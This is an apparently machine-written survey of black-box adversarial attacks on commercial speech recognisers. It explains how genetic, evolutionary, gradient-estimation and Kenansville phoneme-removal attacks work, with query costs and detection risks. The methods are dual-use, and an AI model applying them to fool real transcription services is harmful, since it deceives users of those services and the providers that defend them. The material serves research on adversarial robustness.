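# Phonetic guidance in query-efficient black-box attacks on speech recognition

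## How speech recognisers can be attacked through their transcripts

A speech recogniser turns audio into text. Voice assistants, video captions and telephone transcription all rely on one, and companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell access to theirs over the internet. The customer sends a recording and receives a transcript. An attacker can buy the same service, send recordings with small changes, and compare the transcripts to look for a change that people hardly notice but that produces the wrong text. The altered recording is called an adversarial example, the change is a perturbation, and each submission together with its transcript is a query.

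Genetic algorithms, which search by mixing random changes and keeping the most successful, needed hundreds of thousands of queries and days of running time for a single recording, according to Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. Phonetic guidance means using knowledge about speech to shorten such a search. The knowledge may concern which sound to alter, which fragment of speech to start from, or which representation of language to search in. The reasons this might help lie in how a recogniser processes a recording and how little of that processing shows in the transcript.

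### From a second of audio to a line of text

At 16 kHz, a common sampling rate for microphone speech, a computer stores a one-second clip as 16,000 numbers, each a measurement of air pressure at one instant. Words are hard to identify directly from these numbers, so most recognisers first work out which frequencies the clip contains at each moment.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the usual procedure in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A 25-millisecond window (400 samples) slides along the one-second clip in steps of 10 milliseconds, which gives about 100 overlapping frames. A Fourier transform computes the energy at each frequency in each frame. A bank of filters then adds up that energy in bands spaced on the mel scale, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because human hearing has finer resolution at low frequencies. The last step takes the logarithm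 of each band's energy. With 128 bands, the result is a grid of 100 by 128 numbers called the log mel spectrogram.

In the classical design, an acoustic model takes these features and estimates how probable each speech sound is in each frame. A pronunciation dictionary links sounds to words, a language model supplies the probability of each sequence of words, and a search procedure picks the text with the best combined score. The acoustic model cannot distinguish words that sound the same, such as "flour" and "flower", so the recogniser uses the language model to choose between them based on the rest of the sentence.

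Most current recognisers merge these stages into one neural network, trained as a whole to turn features into text. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in the survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, sort such systems by how they align a long series of frames with a short series of letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs one letter or a blank for every frame, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "d i i _ n n _ n e r r" becomes "dinner". A CTC model treats each frame's letter as independent of the others given the audio, so it learns no language model, and designers usually add one. A recurrent neural network transducer adds a small network that takes the preceding output into account. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe OpenAI's Whisper, which is an encoder-decoder system. Its encoder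 halves the 100 frames to 50 vectors, and its decoder then acts as a language model with access to the audio, generating each piece of text from the audio and the text so far.

Most end-to-end systems use letters or pieces of words as their units and have no list of phonemes. Prabhavalkar and colleagues point out that this makes alignment with the audio less natural, because each sound in "knife" occupies some stretch of the audio but the silent k does not. Phonetic guidance is therefore knowledge about the speech signal rather than about the recogniser's inner workings. Experiments are needed to show whether a network trained on letters has weak points that follow phonetic patterns.

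The input is also much larger than the output. A word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, so the clip's sixteen thousand numbers become a transcript of perhaps four words, or twenty letters. A vast number of different waveforms must share a transcript, and most small changes to a waveform leave the text unchanged.

### Speech sounds and their traces in the signal

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language, as the first sounds of "bee" and "tea" do. English has about 44. Abdullah and colleagues group them by how speakers produce them, and the groups look quite different in a recording.

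| Class | What the speaker does | Trace in the signal | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | Leaves the vocal tract open while the vocal folds vibrate | Long, loud, regular wave with a few strong frequency bands | beet, bait, boy |
| Fricatives | Forces air through a narrow gap | Irregular hiss, spread over higher frequencies, generally above 1 kHz | sea, thin |
| Stops | Blocks the air, then releases it | Short silence, then a burst across many frequencies | bee, gap, tea |
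| Nasals | Sends air through the nose | Weak, mostly low frequencies | noon, mom |

The two remaining groups, both smaller, are affricates and glides. An affricate is a stop that runs straight into a fricative, like the first sound in "joke". A glide resembles a vowel but functions as a consonant, like the first sound in "yes".

The strong bands in a vowel are its formants, frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat amplifies. The lowest two are the most useful for identifying the vowel. In a recording of one woman saying "she just had a baby", Jurafsky and Martin measure them at 540 and 2,581 Hz for the vowel of "she", and at 930 and 1,860 Hz for the vowel of "had". The values vary between speakers, but the pattern holds. This information is at low frequencies, where the mel filters have their finest resolution. The hiss of a fricative and the burst of a stop are at higher frequencies,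 where the filters are coarser, and matter less for recognition.

Speech sounds overlap, although the table shows them as separate units. The tongue, lips and jaw need time to move, so they start moving towards the next sound before the current one has ended, and their positions are still affected by the previous one. Phoneticians call this coarticulation. A transcription of the phrase "kind of in between", made by ear from a telephone conversation, has no d at the end of "kind", and the n of "in" has become an m because the lips are already closing for the b of "between". In another recording, the d of "had" shifts towards a j sound before "your".

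This blurring complicates any attack aimed at a single phoneme, because the boundaries between phonemes are matters of judgement and a change to one sound also disturbs evidence about its neighbours. Recognisers also use evidence from the surrounding sounds. A single filter in Whisper's first layer covers about 40 milliseconds, and the layers above it take in the whole clip.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

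Attacks are either untargeted or targeted. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, illustrates both with a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser returns anything other than "lock", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the recogniser returns a text the attacker chose beforehand, such as "open". Some targets are harder to reach than others, and "clock" is probably easier to reach from "lock" than "open" is.

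The difficulty of either goal depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient, which gives the most helpful direction of change for each of the 16,000 samples. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes an early targeted attack in which Carlini and Wagner used this access to refine a waveform step by step until the recogniser transcribed it as the phrase they wanted. Companies rarely expose the internals of production systems, so *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), which covers the related task of recognising speakers, treats white-box results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve.

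In a score-based attack, the attacker can see the model's output probabilities but not its inner workings. For the recording above, the model might return "lock" at 90 per cent, "look" at 7 and "lokk" at 3. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "lock" to 85 per cent, the attacker knows that the change is in the right direction, even though "lock" is still the best guess. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the best guess, which stays the same and so doesn't reveal this progress. According to *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), most commercial services give attackers only the best guess.

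Terms for an attacker's level of access vary between papers. Guo and colleagues use "grey-box" for access to scores, whereas the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues uses it for knowledge of some of the system's components, such as feature extraction. The survey also has a fourth level, "no-box", for an attacker who cannot query the target.

An attacker without useful access to the target can make an adversarial example on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses this set-up, giving the attacker full access to a public recogniser but no interaction with the target while making the example. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that speech examples made with gradients almost never transferred between models, even between two copies of one recogniser trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed.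 The result applies to recognisers of that time, and researchers no longer consider the question settled, but it explains why so much research tries to search the target directly with fewer queries.

### The search problem

Write the recogniser as a function $f$ from waveforms to texts. Let $x$ be the clip, a list of $N = 16{,}000$ samples, let $y$ be its correct transcript, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation, a list of the same length. The untargeted problem is

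$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

and the targeted problem replaces the condition with $f(x+\delta) = t$ for a chosen text $t$. The bars stand for some measure of size. (If the recogniser already gets the clean clip wrong, $\delta = 0$ solves the untargeted problem, so only clips that it transcribes correctly make a fair test.)

A white-box attacker can replace the hard condition with a loss $\ell$ and minimise $\ell(f(x+\delta), t) + c\,\|\delta\|$. The loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target text, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily louder perturbations are penalised. This sum changes smoothly with $\delta$, so the attacker can reduce it by gradient descent.

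With transcripts alone there is no such slope. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, write the decision-based objective as

$$L(\delta) = \begin{cases} \|\delta\|_p & \text{if } f(x+\delta) = t, \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The value is infinite wherever the attack fails, so the attacker cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Searches of this type therefore tend to start from audio that the recogniser already transcribes as $t$, typically a recording of the target phrase. The attacker moves this step by step towards harmless audio, querying the recogniser at each step to check that the transcript is still $t$. The starting point, or initialisation, determines how far the search has to move, and choosing it is one of the places where knowledge of speech could help.

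In practice, an attacker can learn somewhat more from a transcript than whether the attack succeeded. The attacker can count how many letters still differ from the target to measure progress, though only in jumps. But the service may return no text at all, as Google's did when Guo and colleagues mixed the words "stop" and "backward" into one clip. By contrast, an image classifier given a blend of a cat and a dog still gave "cat" a score of 89 per cent. One clip on one service is thin evidence for a general rule, but it shows that a query can be used up without showing the attacker how to change the audio.

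The number of dimensions adds to the difficulty. The simplest way to estimate a gradient without access to the model's internals is to change each audio sample slightly, one at a time, and measure the effect on the output. For a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, this takes 16,000 queries for a single step, and it only works if the recogniser returns scores. If it returns only transcripts, nearly all of those queries would produce the same text as before.

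### Measuring the damage and the disturbance

The condition $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ holds whether the transcript has one wrong letter or is complete nonsense, so papers also report how wrong a transcript is. The standard measure for English is the word error rate (WER). It is the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one transcript into the other, divided by the number of words in the correct one. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, using letters and spaces instead of words.

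Suppose the correct text is "lock the door" and the recogniser returns "clock the floor". Turning the first into the second takes three edits: insert a c before "lock", replace the d of "door" with an f, and insert an l after it. The correct text has 13 characters including spaces, so

$$\text{CER} = \frac{3}{13} \approx 23\%.$$

Two of the three words are wrong, so the WER is 67 per cent. The CER for the same transcript is much lower, so figures from papers that use different measures cannot be compared directly. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, for instance, reports WER for English and CER for Chinese. Both rates can exceed 100 per cent, because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

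An error rate under attack also has to be compared with the rate without an attack. In the figures that Jurafsky and Martin collect from around 2023 and 2024, good recognisers had a word error rate (WER) of 1.4 per cent on clean audiobook recordings, but 25.5 per cent on dinner-party conversations recorded with distant microphones. A 30 per cent WER under attack would therefore be a large increase in the first setting but a small one in the second.

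On the other side of the ledger is how much of the perturbation people can hear. The simplest measure is the L2 norm, or L2 distortion, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_N^2}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the perturbation with the speech it sits on. If $P$ is the average of the squared samples, then

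$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta} \text{ decibels.}$$

A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation relative to the speech. If the speech has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation has one of 0.01, the power ratio is 100 and the SNR is 20 dB. Over 16,000 samples, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 1.26. If the clip were twice as long, with speech and perturbation at the same amplitudes, the SNR would be the same but the L2 norm would be larger, so L2 norms can only be compared well between clips of equal length and loudness.

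Both measures are calculated over the whole clip, so a short click can have the same values as a faint hiss. This matters for attacks on single phonemes. Concentrating the same perturbation energy into 50 milliseconds, a twentieth of the clip, changes neither the L2 norm nor the overall SNR. But the perturbation's power is twenty times higher during those 50 milliseconds, and the local SNR falls from 20 dB to about 7 dB if the speech there is of average loudness.

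Perceived loudness is not proportional to a sound's energy. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a tone's intensity must rise eightfold before it sounds twice as loud. Loud sounds also hide quieter ones close to them in time and frequency, an effect called masking. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* notes that Qin and colleagues used masking to place a white-box perturbation where listeners would miss it. Listening tests remain better evidence than numerical measures of distortion. These measures barely apply to some attacks, because the attacker does not try to preserve the original speech and only wants audio that people cannot understand.

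### Why queries are costly

Papers most often cite cost as the reason to save queries, but two published estimates for Google's service differ by a factor of 400. Cheng and colleagues put 300,000 queries at about $1,200, or 0.4 cents each. Guo and colleagues quote $0.00001 per second of audio, which would make 300,000 one-second queries cost $3. Neither figure is a current price. Even at the higher price, a thousand queries cost $4, so the difference in cost between an attack that needs a few hundred queries and one that needs a few thousand is small. Cost begins to matter when a search takes hundreds of thousands of queries, or when the attacker needs a fresh adversarial example for every recording.

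Time is the harder limit. The timings in *PhantomSound* imply roughly one query per second, at which rate 300,000 queries take about three and a half days. The provider may also change its model during that time. Cheng and colleagues report that retraining a recogniser on new data can disable adversarial examples that worked before, and the attacker then has to repeat the whole search.

The attacker also risks being noticed. A decision-based search submits nearly the same clip over and over, which is unusual for a customer and easy to describe in a rule. In the Kenansville paper, Abdullah and colleagues assume that the defender watches incoming queries and can cut off anyone who sends too many. Cheng and colleagues warn that frequent, similar audio may trigger intrusion detection. Neither warning includes a figure for how many queries a commercial provider tolerates.

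## Searching without phonetic knowledge: evolution, gradient estimates and learned predictors

Most query-based attacks treat a recording as a list of numbers, without using the fact that it contains speech. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers developed versions of these searches that need far fewer queries. A fair test of phonetic guidance therefore compares it with the best of these searches, not only with the genetic algorithms that needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

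### Genetic algorithms with access to scores

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) attacks a small network that sorts one-second clips into ten words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". The attack is score-based because it uses the probability that the network returns for each word. It starts with a population of copies of the clip, each with random noise added to some samples. The noise changes only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits that store a sample, which keeps it below 1 per cent of the maximum amplitude. The algorithm scores each copy by the probability of the target word and picks parents, favouring those with high scores. It then builds each child by mixing the samples of two parents, occasionally adds fresh noise, and repeats these steps with the children.

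The attack tried to turn each of 500 clips into each of the nine other words. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87 per cent succeeded within 500 rounds. In a listening test with 23 people, 89 per cent of the answers still named the original word and 0.6 per cent named the target. The number of queries is the number of rounds times the population size, which the paper does not give.

A network with ten possible answers is an easy target compared with one that can write any text. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, moved the genetic algorithm to DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser that Baidu designed and Mozilla released as open source. DeepSpeech outputs a probability for every character 50 times a second. Many frame-by-frame sequences $\pi$ collapse to the same target text $t$ once the decoder merges repeats and deletes blanks, so the probability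 of $t$ is a sum over all of them:

$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to t} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i},$$

where $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of the sequence's character in frame $i$. This sum can rise long before the transcript changes, which gives the search something to climb.

Taori and colleagues restricted the noise to frequencies above 7 kHz, where people hear less well, and raised the mutation rate whenever the best score stopped improving. Once the transcript was within two edits of the target, they switched to estimating the gradient one audio sample at a time, testing only 100 randomly chosen samples per round to limit the number of queries.

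After 3,000 rounds, 35 of 100 clips produced exactly the intended two-word phrase, and the transcripts were on average 2.3 edits away from it. The test also used a simplified recogniser. DeepSpeech normally keeps up to 500 candidate texts while decoding, but here it took the most likely character in each frame. Taori and colleagues don't give the total number of queries. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) put it at about 300,000 in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, which is 100 per round.

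### Occam: evolution with transcripts alone

Zheng and colleagues' own attack, Occam, needs no scores and minimises the decision-based objective described earlier. It starts from synthesised speech of the target phrase and moves towards the harmless recording $x$, first by binary search along the straight line between the two. Fifteen queries can locate, to within 1/32,768 of the line's length, the point where the transcript changes.

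From there, Occam proposes small random moves. If $x^*$ is the best audio so far, a new candidate is

$$x^*_{\text{new}} = x^* + \mu\,(x - x^*) + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C).$$

The middle term pulls the audio towards the harmless recording, and $z$ is random noise. The candidate replaces $x^*$ only if it is closer to $x$ and the recogniser still returns the target text. Each success multiplies the pull $\mu$ by 1.5, and each failure multiplies it by $1.5^{-1/4}$, or about 0.9. Four failures cancel one success, so the pull settles at a strength where about one candidate in five succeeds.

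The matrix $C$ determines how much the noise varies at each sample. Adjusting it is the main idea of CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. At the start, $C$ treats all samples alike. After each successful step, two updates follow:

$$P \leftarrow (1-c_c)\,P + \sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)}\;\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad C \leftarrow (1-c_{cov})\,C + c_{cov}\,PP^{T}.$$

$P$ is a weighted sum of successful steps in which older steps count less. With $c_c = 0.01$, it covers roughly the last hundred. If those steps repeatedly changed a sample in the same direction, the changes add up, the sample's entry in $C$ grows, and later candidates vary that sample more. Changes in opposite directions cancel. A full matrix for 16,000 samples would have 256 million entries, so Zheng and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which can record how far each sample should move but not which samples should move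 together.

CMA-ES works poorly with many variables, because a random move that changes all of them at once rarely helps. Occam therefore adds cooperative co-evolution, which divides the samples into groups and improves one group at a time. Suppose Occam divides a clip of 16,000 samples into eight groups of 2,000. It tries 30 candidates for each group, sending each candidate to the recogniser as a complete clip with the other seven groups taken from the best solution so far. One pass through all the groups takes 240 queries, plus 15 for a new binary search. A budget of 30,000 queries covers about 118 passes, not counting the short trials Occam uses to decide whether to double or halve the number of groups.

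Occam can group samples in four ways: consecutively, at random, by similar entries in $C$, or by dissimilar entries in $C$. It more often chooses whichever way has recently brought the audio closer to the original. The choice does not depend on speech sounds, so a group of consecutive samples may begin in the middle of a vowel and end in the middle of the next consonant.

Zheng and colleagues tested Occam on commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, with ten clips for each. All 50 attacks succeeded, but this follows from the method. The search starts from audio with the right transcript and never accepts a candidate without it, so the attacker has a working example whenever the budget runs out. Five other decision-based attacks in the same test also scored 100 per cent. They differed in how loud the perturbation still was at the end:

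| Attack | How it searches | Average SNR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Occam | CMA-ES on groups of samples | 14.4 dB |
| Boundary Attack | Random walk along the boundary | 8.5 dB |
| Evolutionary attack | CMA-ES on all samples together | 7.1 dB |
| Differential evolution | Combinations of earlier candidates | 6.4 dB |
| HopSkipJump | Gradient estimated from yes-or-no answers | 6.3 dB |
| Opt-attack | Gradient estimated from measured distances | 6.2 dB |

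The gap of 7.3 dB between Occam and CMA-ES on all samples means that Occam's perturbation had less than a fifth of the power.

Occam's budget was 30,000 queries per example, except on Google, where it was 10,000. This probably explains why later papers give its query count as either "over 10,000" or "about 30,000". Both figures are budgets set in advance rather than the average number of queries needed for success, and an attacker willing to accept louder noise could stop earlier.

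Even at 14 dB, the perturbation is often audible. When Zheng and colleagues played Occam's examples to 30 volunteers, the listeners heard talking in the background in 26 per cent of cases at 16 dB, 37 per cent at 14 dB and 75 per cent at 10 dB. At 14 dB, they made out most of the words after a single hearing in only about 7 per cent of cases.

The final SNR also varied widely, from 9 to 38 dB, across 60 target phrases tested on Alibaba's service with 30,000 queries each. Since the method and number of queries were the same for every phrase, some combinations of target phrase and original recording must be far easier to attack than others. An attacker who could recognise the easy combinations in advance would save many queries.

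Untargeted attacks were much cheaper. After only 200 queries, Occam's perturbations had SNRs between 29 and 40 dB on the five services, and CMA-ES without groups did nearly as well. (The same paper also describes a variant of Occam that sends no queries at all.)

### Estimating a gradient from yes-or-no answers

Evolutionary searches make random moves and keep the good ones. Another approach uses a batch of queries to work out a good direction before moving. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced an efficient version for image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to speech.

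Sign-OPT separates the shape of a perturbation from its size. For a direction $\theta$, define

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\!\left(x + \lambda \tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y\right\}.$$

For audio, $\theta$ is a noise pattern and $g(\theta)$ is the lowest level at which adding it changes the transcript. The attacker looks for the pattern with the lowest such level. Unlike the transcript, $g$ usually changes smoothly, so it has a gradient. However, measuring $g$ at one point takes tens of queries because the attacker finds the level by binary search. An earlier attack that estimated the gradient from such measurements needed around 20,000 queries per image.

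Cheng, Singh and colleagues noticed that a single query shows whether a new pattern is better, though not by how much. The attacker changes the pattern slightly, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \epsilon u$ with $u$ random, and adds it at the old level $g(\theta)$. If the output is already wrong, the new pattern needs a lower level, and the sign of the change is −1. If the output is still correct, the sign is +1. With $Q$ random directions, the gradient estimate is

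$$\hat g = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q,$$

and the attacker moves $\theta$ a step in the opposite direction. On three standard image datasets, this took five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

An idealised calculation shows how good such an estimate can be for audio. Assume that every answer gives the correct sign and that each $u_q$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Split each $u_q$ into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. Multiplying by the sign makes all the parts along the gradient point the same way. Their average length is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so they add up to about $0.80\,Q$. The parts at right angles have no connection with the sign and mostly cancel, which leaves a random vector of length about $\sqrt{Qd}$. When $Q$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine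 of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

$$\cos \approx \frac{Q\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{Qd}} = \sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi d}}.$$

For 30 queries and a one-second clip with $d = 16{,}000$, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.035. The angle between them is then 88 degrees, so nearly all of the step is perpendicular to the true gradient. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees would take about 8,400 queries for a single step. The estimate may be more or less accurate on real recognisers, since their boundaries are not smooth and their gradients are not spread evenly over the clip.

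The lack of scores limits the attacker less here than the number of samples does. If the recogniser also returned the size of each change, the same calculation would give $\sqrt{Q/d}$, or 0.043 instead of 0.035. The greater benefit of scores is that an attacker can use them to measure a slope anywhere, while an attacker with only transcripts must first find the boundary and then return to it after every step.

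Reducing $d$ helps only if the remaining samples hold enough of the gradient. Suppose the attacker varies only $k$ samples, which hold a share $r$ of the gradient's squared length. The cosine becomes $\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{2Q/\pi k}$, which is an improvement when $r$ is greater than $k/d$. A 50-millisecond speech sound takes up 800 samples, or 5 per cent of a one-second clip. If it held half of the squared gradient, 30 queries would give a cosine of 0.11, the same as 300 queries spread over the whole clip. Varying only those 800 samples would make the estimate worse if they held less than 5 per cent. Knowledge of phonetics can save queries in this way only if it identifies stretches of sound that hold a disproportionate share of the squared gradient.

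The results from commercial services are consistent with this but don't prove it. HopSkipJump also estimates gradients from yes-or-no answers, and in Zheng and colleagues' targeted tests it ended with louder noise than a random walk did. Attackers can also get more from each gradient estimate by reusing it, as PhantomSound later did.

### Finding the samples that matter

Two attacks on DeepSpeech reduced the number of samples by looking for the influential ones during the search. Both need the recogniser's output probabilities. In *Towards query-efficient adversarial attacks against automatic speech recognition systems*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced the selective gradient estimation attack (SGEA), which uses the results of earlier rounds to choose a small batch of samples to change next. They report that it raised the success rate from 35 to 98 per cent and cut queries by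 66 per cent. The 35 per cent matches Taori and colleagues' result.

SGEA did less well in the Occam paper, which shares several authors with the SGEA paper. With a budget of 200,000 queries per clip, or 100,000 for songs, SGEA reached the target text in 19 of 30 attempts. Taori and colleagues' algorithm again did worse, succeeding in 3 of 30. The success rates depend on the clips, the target phrases and the query budget.

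In *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that only about 5 per cent of the 32,000 samples in a two-second clip had a gradient of at least 80 per cent of the maximum. For most of the others, it was almost zero. They also point out that the influential samples change as the perturbation grows, so SGEA's choices late in the search are hardly better than random.

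Their own method, the Monte Carlo gradient sign attack (MGSA), looks for influential samples with a search tree. The root of the tree contains every sample in the clip. The algorithm splits this set at random into eight branches and tests each branch by shifting a few of its samples together and recording the change in the loss. It then chooses the branch with the highest value

$$V = \frac{S}{\sum S} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

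where $S$ is the branch's average effect on the loss, $N$ is the number of earlier visits to the branch, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the set it came from. The second term favours branches with few visits, so that one unlucky test does not rule out a good branch for ever. Four splits reduce 32,000 samples to groups of about eight, close to the size at which splitting stops. After several such searches, MGSA estimates the sign of the gradient for the selected samples and changes them. It also updates the samples that have moved most consistently in earlier rounds.

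With a limit of 300,000 queries, MGSA succeeded on 98 per cent of LibriSpeech clips (read audiobooks) and 99 per cent of Common Voice clips (recordings by volunteers). It used 27 per cent fewer queries on average than the best earlier method. The tree accounts for only part of the attack's success. With 50,000 queries, choosing samples at random gave a success rate of 71 per cent, and using the tree raised it to 79 per cent.

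MGSA uses queries to find out which parts of a recording matter. Phonetic guidance would supply some of that information without extra queries if the influential samples cluster in particular speech sounds. The experiments with MGSA do not show whether they do, because the tree splits samples at random and the analysis does not compare their positions with the phonemes in the clip.

### Training a model to stand in for the recogniser

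An attacker can also save queries by training a model on the recogniser's outputs and searching that model instead. Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, did this for untargeted attacks with transcripts alone. Their method, NP-Attack, first queries the recogniser to measure the distance to the boundary, the function $g(\theta)$ from Sign-OPT, in a few random directions. It then trains a small neural network to predict the distance from the direction. Because the attacker owns this network, they can use gradient descent to find directions with a short predicted distance without further queries. The attacker measures the true distances in those directions, adds them to the training data, retrains the network and repeats.

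Training the predictor is easier than copying the recogniser, because the predictor only has to output one number for each perturbation of one clip, not a transcript. However, each new clip needs a new predictor.

Biolková and Nguyen attacked a transformer-based recogniser on 100 LibriSpeech clips that it transcribed correctly. After 5,000 queries, NP-Attack reached an average SNR of 29.4 dB and Sign-OPT 29.3 dB, a difference within the variation between runs. These SNRs compare peak values instead of average power, so they aren't on the same scale as Occam's results. NP-Attack reached this level in fewer queries. When the perturbation could reach a tenth of the maximum amplitude, about 100 queries were enough.

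For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the limit allows noise as strong as the speech. An attack also counted as successful if the transcript changed at all, and the success rate fell when the criterion required more wrong words. Measuring a single distance can take tens of queries, so 100 queries probably cover only a few directions. The result may therefore be due as much to how easily loud noise disturbs a transcript as to the predictor.

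The same experiments show that shortcuts from image attacks do not easily transfer to sound. Biolková and Nguyen had to reduce the number of dimensions to make Bayesian optimisation, a rival method, workable. Confining the perturbation to low frequencies, as an earlier image attack did, worked badly because they had to alter many frequency components before the transcript changed. Combining 100 random noise patterns worked better, but still left Bayesian optimisation almost 10 dB behind NP-Attack.

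In Devil's Whisper (Yuxuan Chen and colleagues, 2020), the attacker trains a full surrogate to approximate the commercial recogniser. Zheng and colleagues list it as needing about 1,500 queries, far fewer than Occam's 30,000. But the surrogate has to be accurate for the target phrases, so the attack works only for a limited set of common ones. It also uses the confidence scores that some services return.

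When Zheng and colleagues reran Devil's Whisper on the five commercial services, it succeeded in 27 of 50 attempts, with an average SNR of 9.2 dB. It succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on the two services that return confidence scores, and in 14 of 30 on the other three, where they had to omit the step that uses those scores. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and the services may have changed since the original experiments, so the rerun is not a neutral measure of how well the attack worked in 2020.

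### The baseline in numbers

The published query counts measure different things, and the table keeps the attacker's goal and access next to each one.

| Attack | Goal | Attacker sees | Queries per example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Two-word target | Scores | About 300,000 (later estimate) | 35% success |
| SGEA | Chosen text | Scores | 66% fewer than earlier work | 98% success; 63% in a later test |
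| MGSA | Chosen text | Scores | At most 300,000 | 98–99% success |
| Devil's Whisper | Chosen text, from a limited set | Confidence scores | About 1,500 | 54% success in a rerun, 9 dB |
| Occam, targeted | Chosen text | Transcript | 30,000 (10,000 on Google) | 100% by construction, 14 dB |
| Occam, untargeted | Any wrong text | Transcript | 200 | 100% success, 29–40 dB |
| NP-Attack | Any wrong text | Transcript | About 100 with the loosest noise limit | High success rate |

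The attacker's goal has the largest effect on the number of queries needed. With the same access, Occam's query budget on most services was 150 times larger for producing a chosen text than for producing any wrong text. An untargeted phonetic attack that needs a few hundred queries therefore offers no advantage over Occam or NP-Attack unless its perturbation is quieter or its transcripts are more badly wrong. A targeted attack that sees only transcripts would be a clear advance at a few hundred queries if it worked for arbitrary phrases and its noise were no louder than Occam's.

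All of these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. DeepSpeech, the target of most of the score-based attacks, belongs to an older generation of recognisers, and the results on commercial services apply only to the models running at the time. The numbers are a suitable baseline for the phonetic attacks of 2019 to 2024, which targeted similar systems, but they do not show how many queries the same searches would need against a recogniser in 2026.

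## Kenansville: choosing which phoneme to alter

The Kenansville attack is named after an error in which a recogniser transcribed an altered recording of the words "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. Abdullah and colleagues released the attack as a preprint in 2019 and presented a revised version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. The attack is untargeted and needs only the recogniser's transcripts. The researchers report that altering a vowel causes an error more often than altering another sound.

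### Removing the weakest parts of a sound

Most searches add noise to a recording, but Kenansville takes something away. Its main version uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a clip of $N$ samples as a sum of $N$ pure tones. The strength of tone $k$ is the magnitude of

$$f_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}.$$

The attacker sets every component weaker than some threshold to zero, converts the rest back into a waveform and submits it. The attacker then raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct, or lowers it to restore some sound quality if the transcript is wrong.

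The perturbation consists of the missing components, so its size follows directly from their energy:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{\text{all}}|f_k|^2}{\sum_{\text{removed}}|f_k|^2}.$$

Removing components that hold 1 per cent of the energy gives an SNR of 20 dB, regardless of their number.

Abdullah and colleagues expect the removal of weak components to affect recognisers more than people, because recognisers have learned to rely on them. The logarithm in the recogniser's features probably contributes to this sensitivity. A frequency band with a ten-thousandth of the energy adds almost nothing to what a listener hears, but emptying it lowers the logarithm of its energy to the minimum the system allows. The preprint's measurements inside DeepSpeech-2, an open-source recogniser, fit this account. The relative change in the network's internal values between original and altered words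 is largest in the early layers, which process short stretches of the spectrogram. The change is smaller in the later layers, which use more context, but does not disappear.

A second version of the attack replaces the DFT with singular spectrum analysis (SSA). SSA lines up overlapping stretches of the waveform, finds the patterns that best account for them, and discards the weakest patterns. Unlike the DFT's pure tones, which are the same for every recording, these patterns are derived from the recording itself. Each pattern mixes several frequencies, so removing a pattern rarely eliminates any frequency completely.

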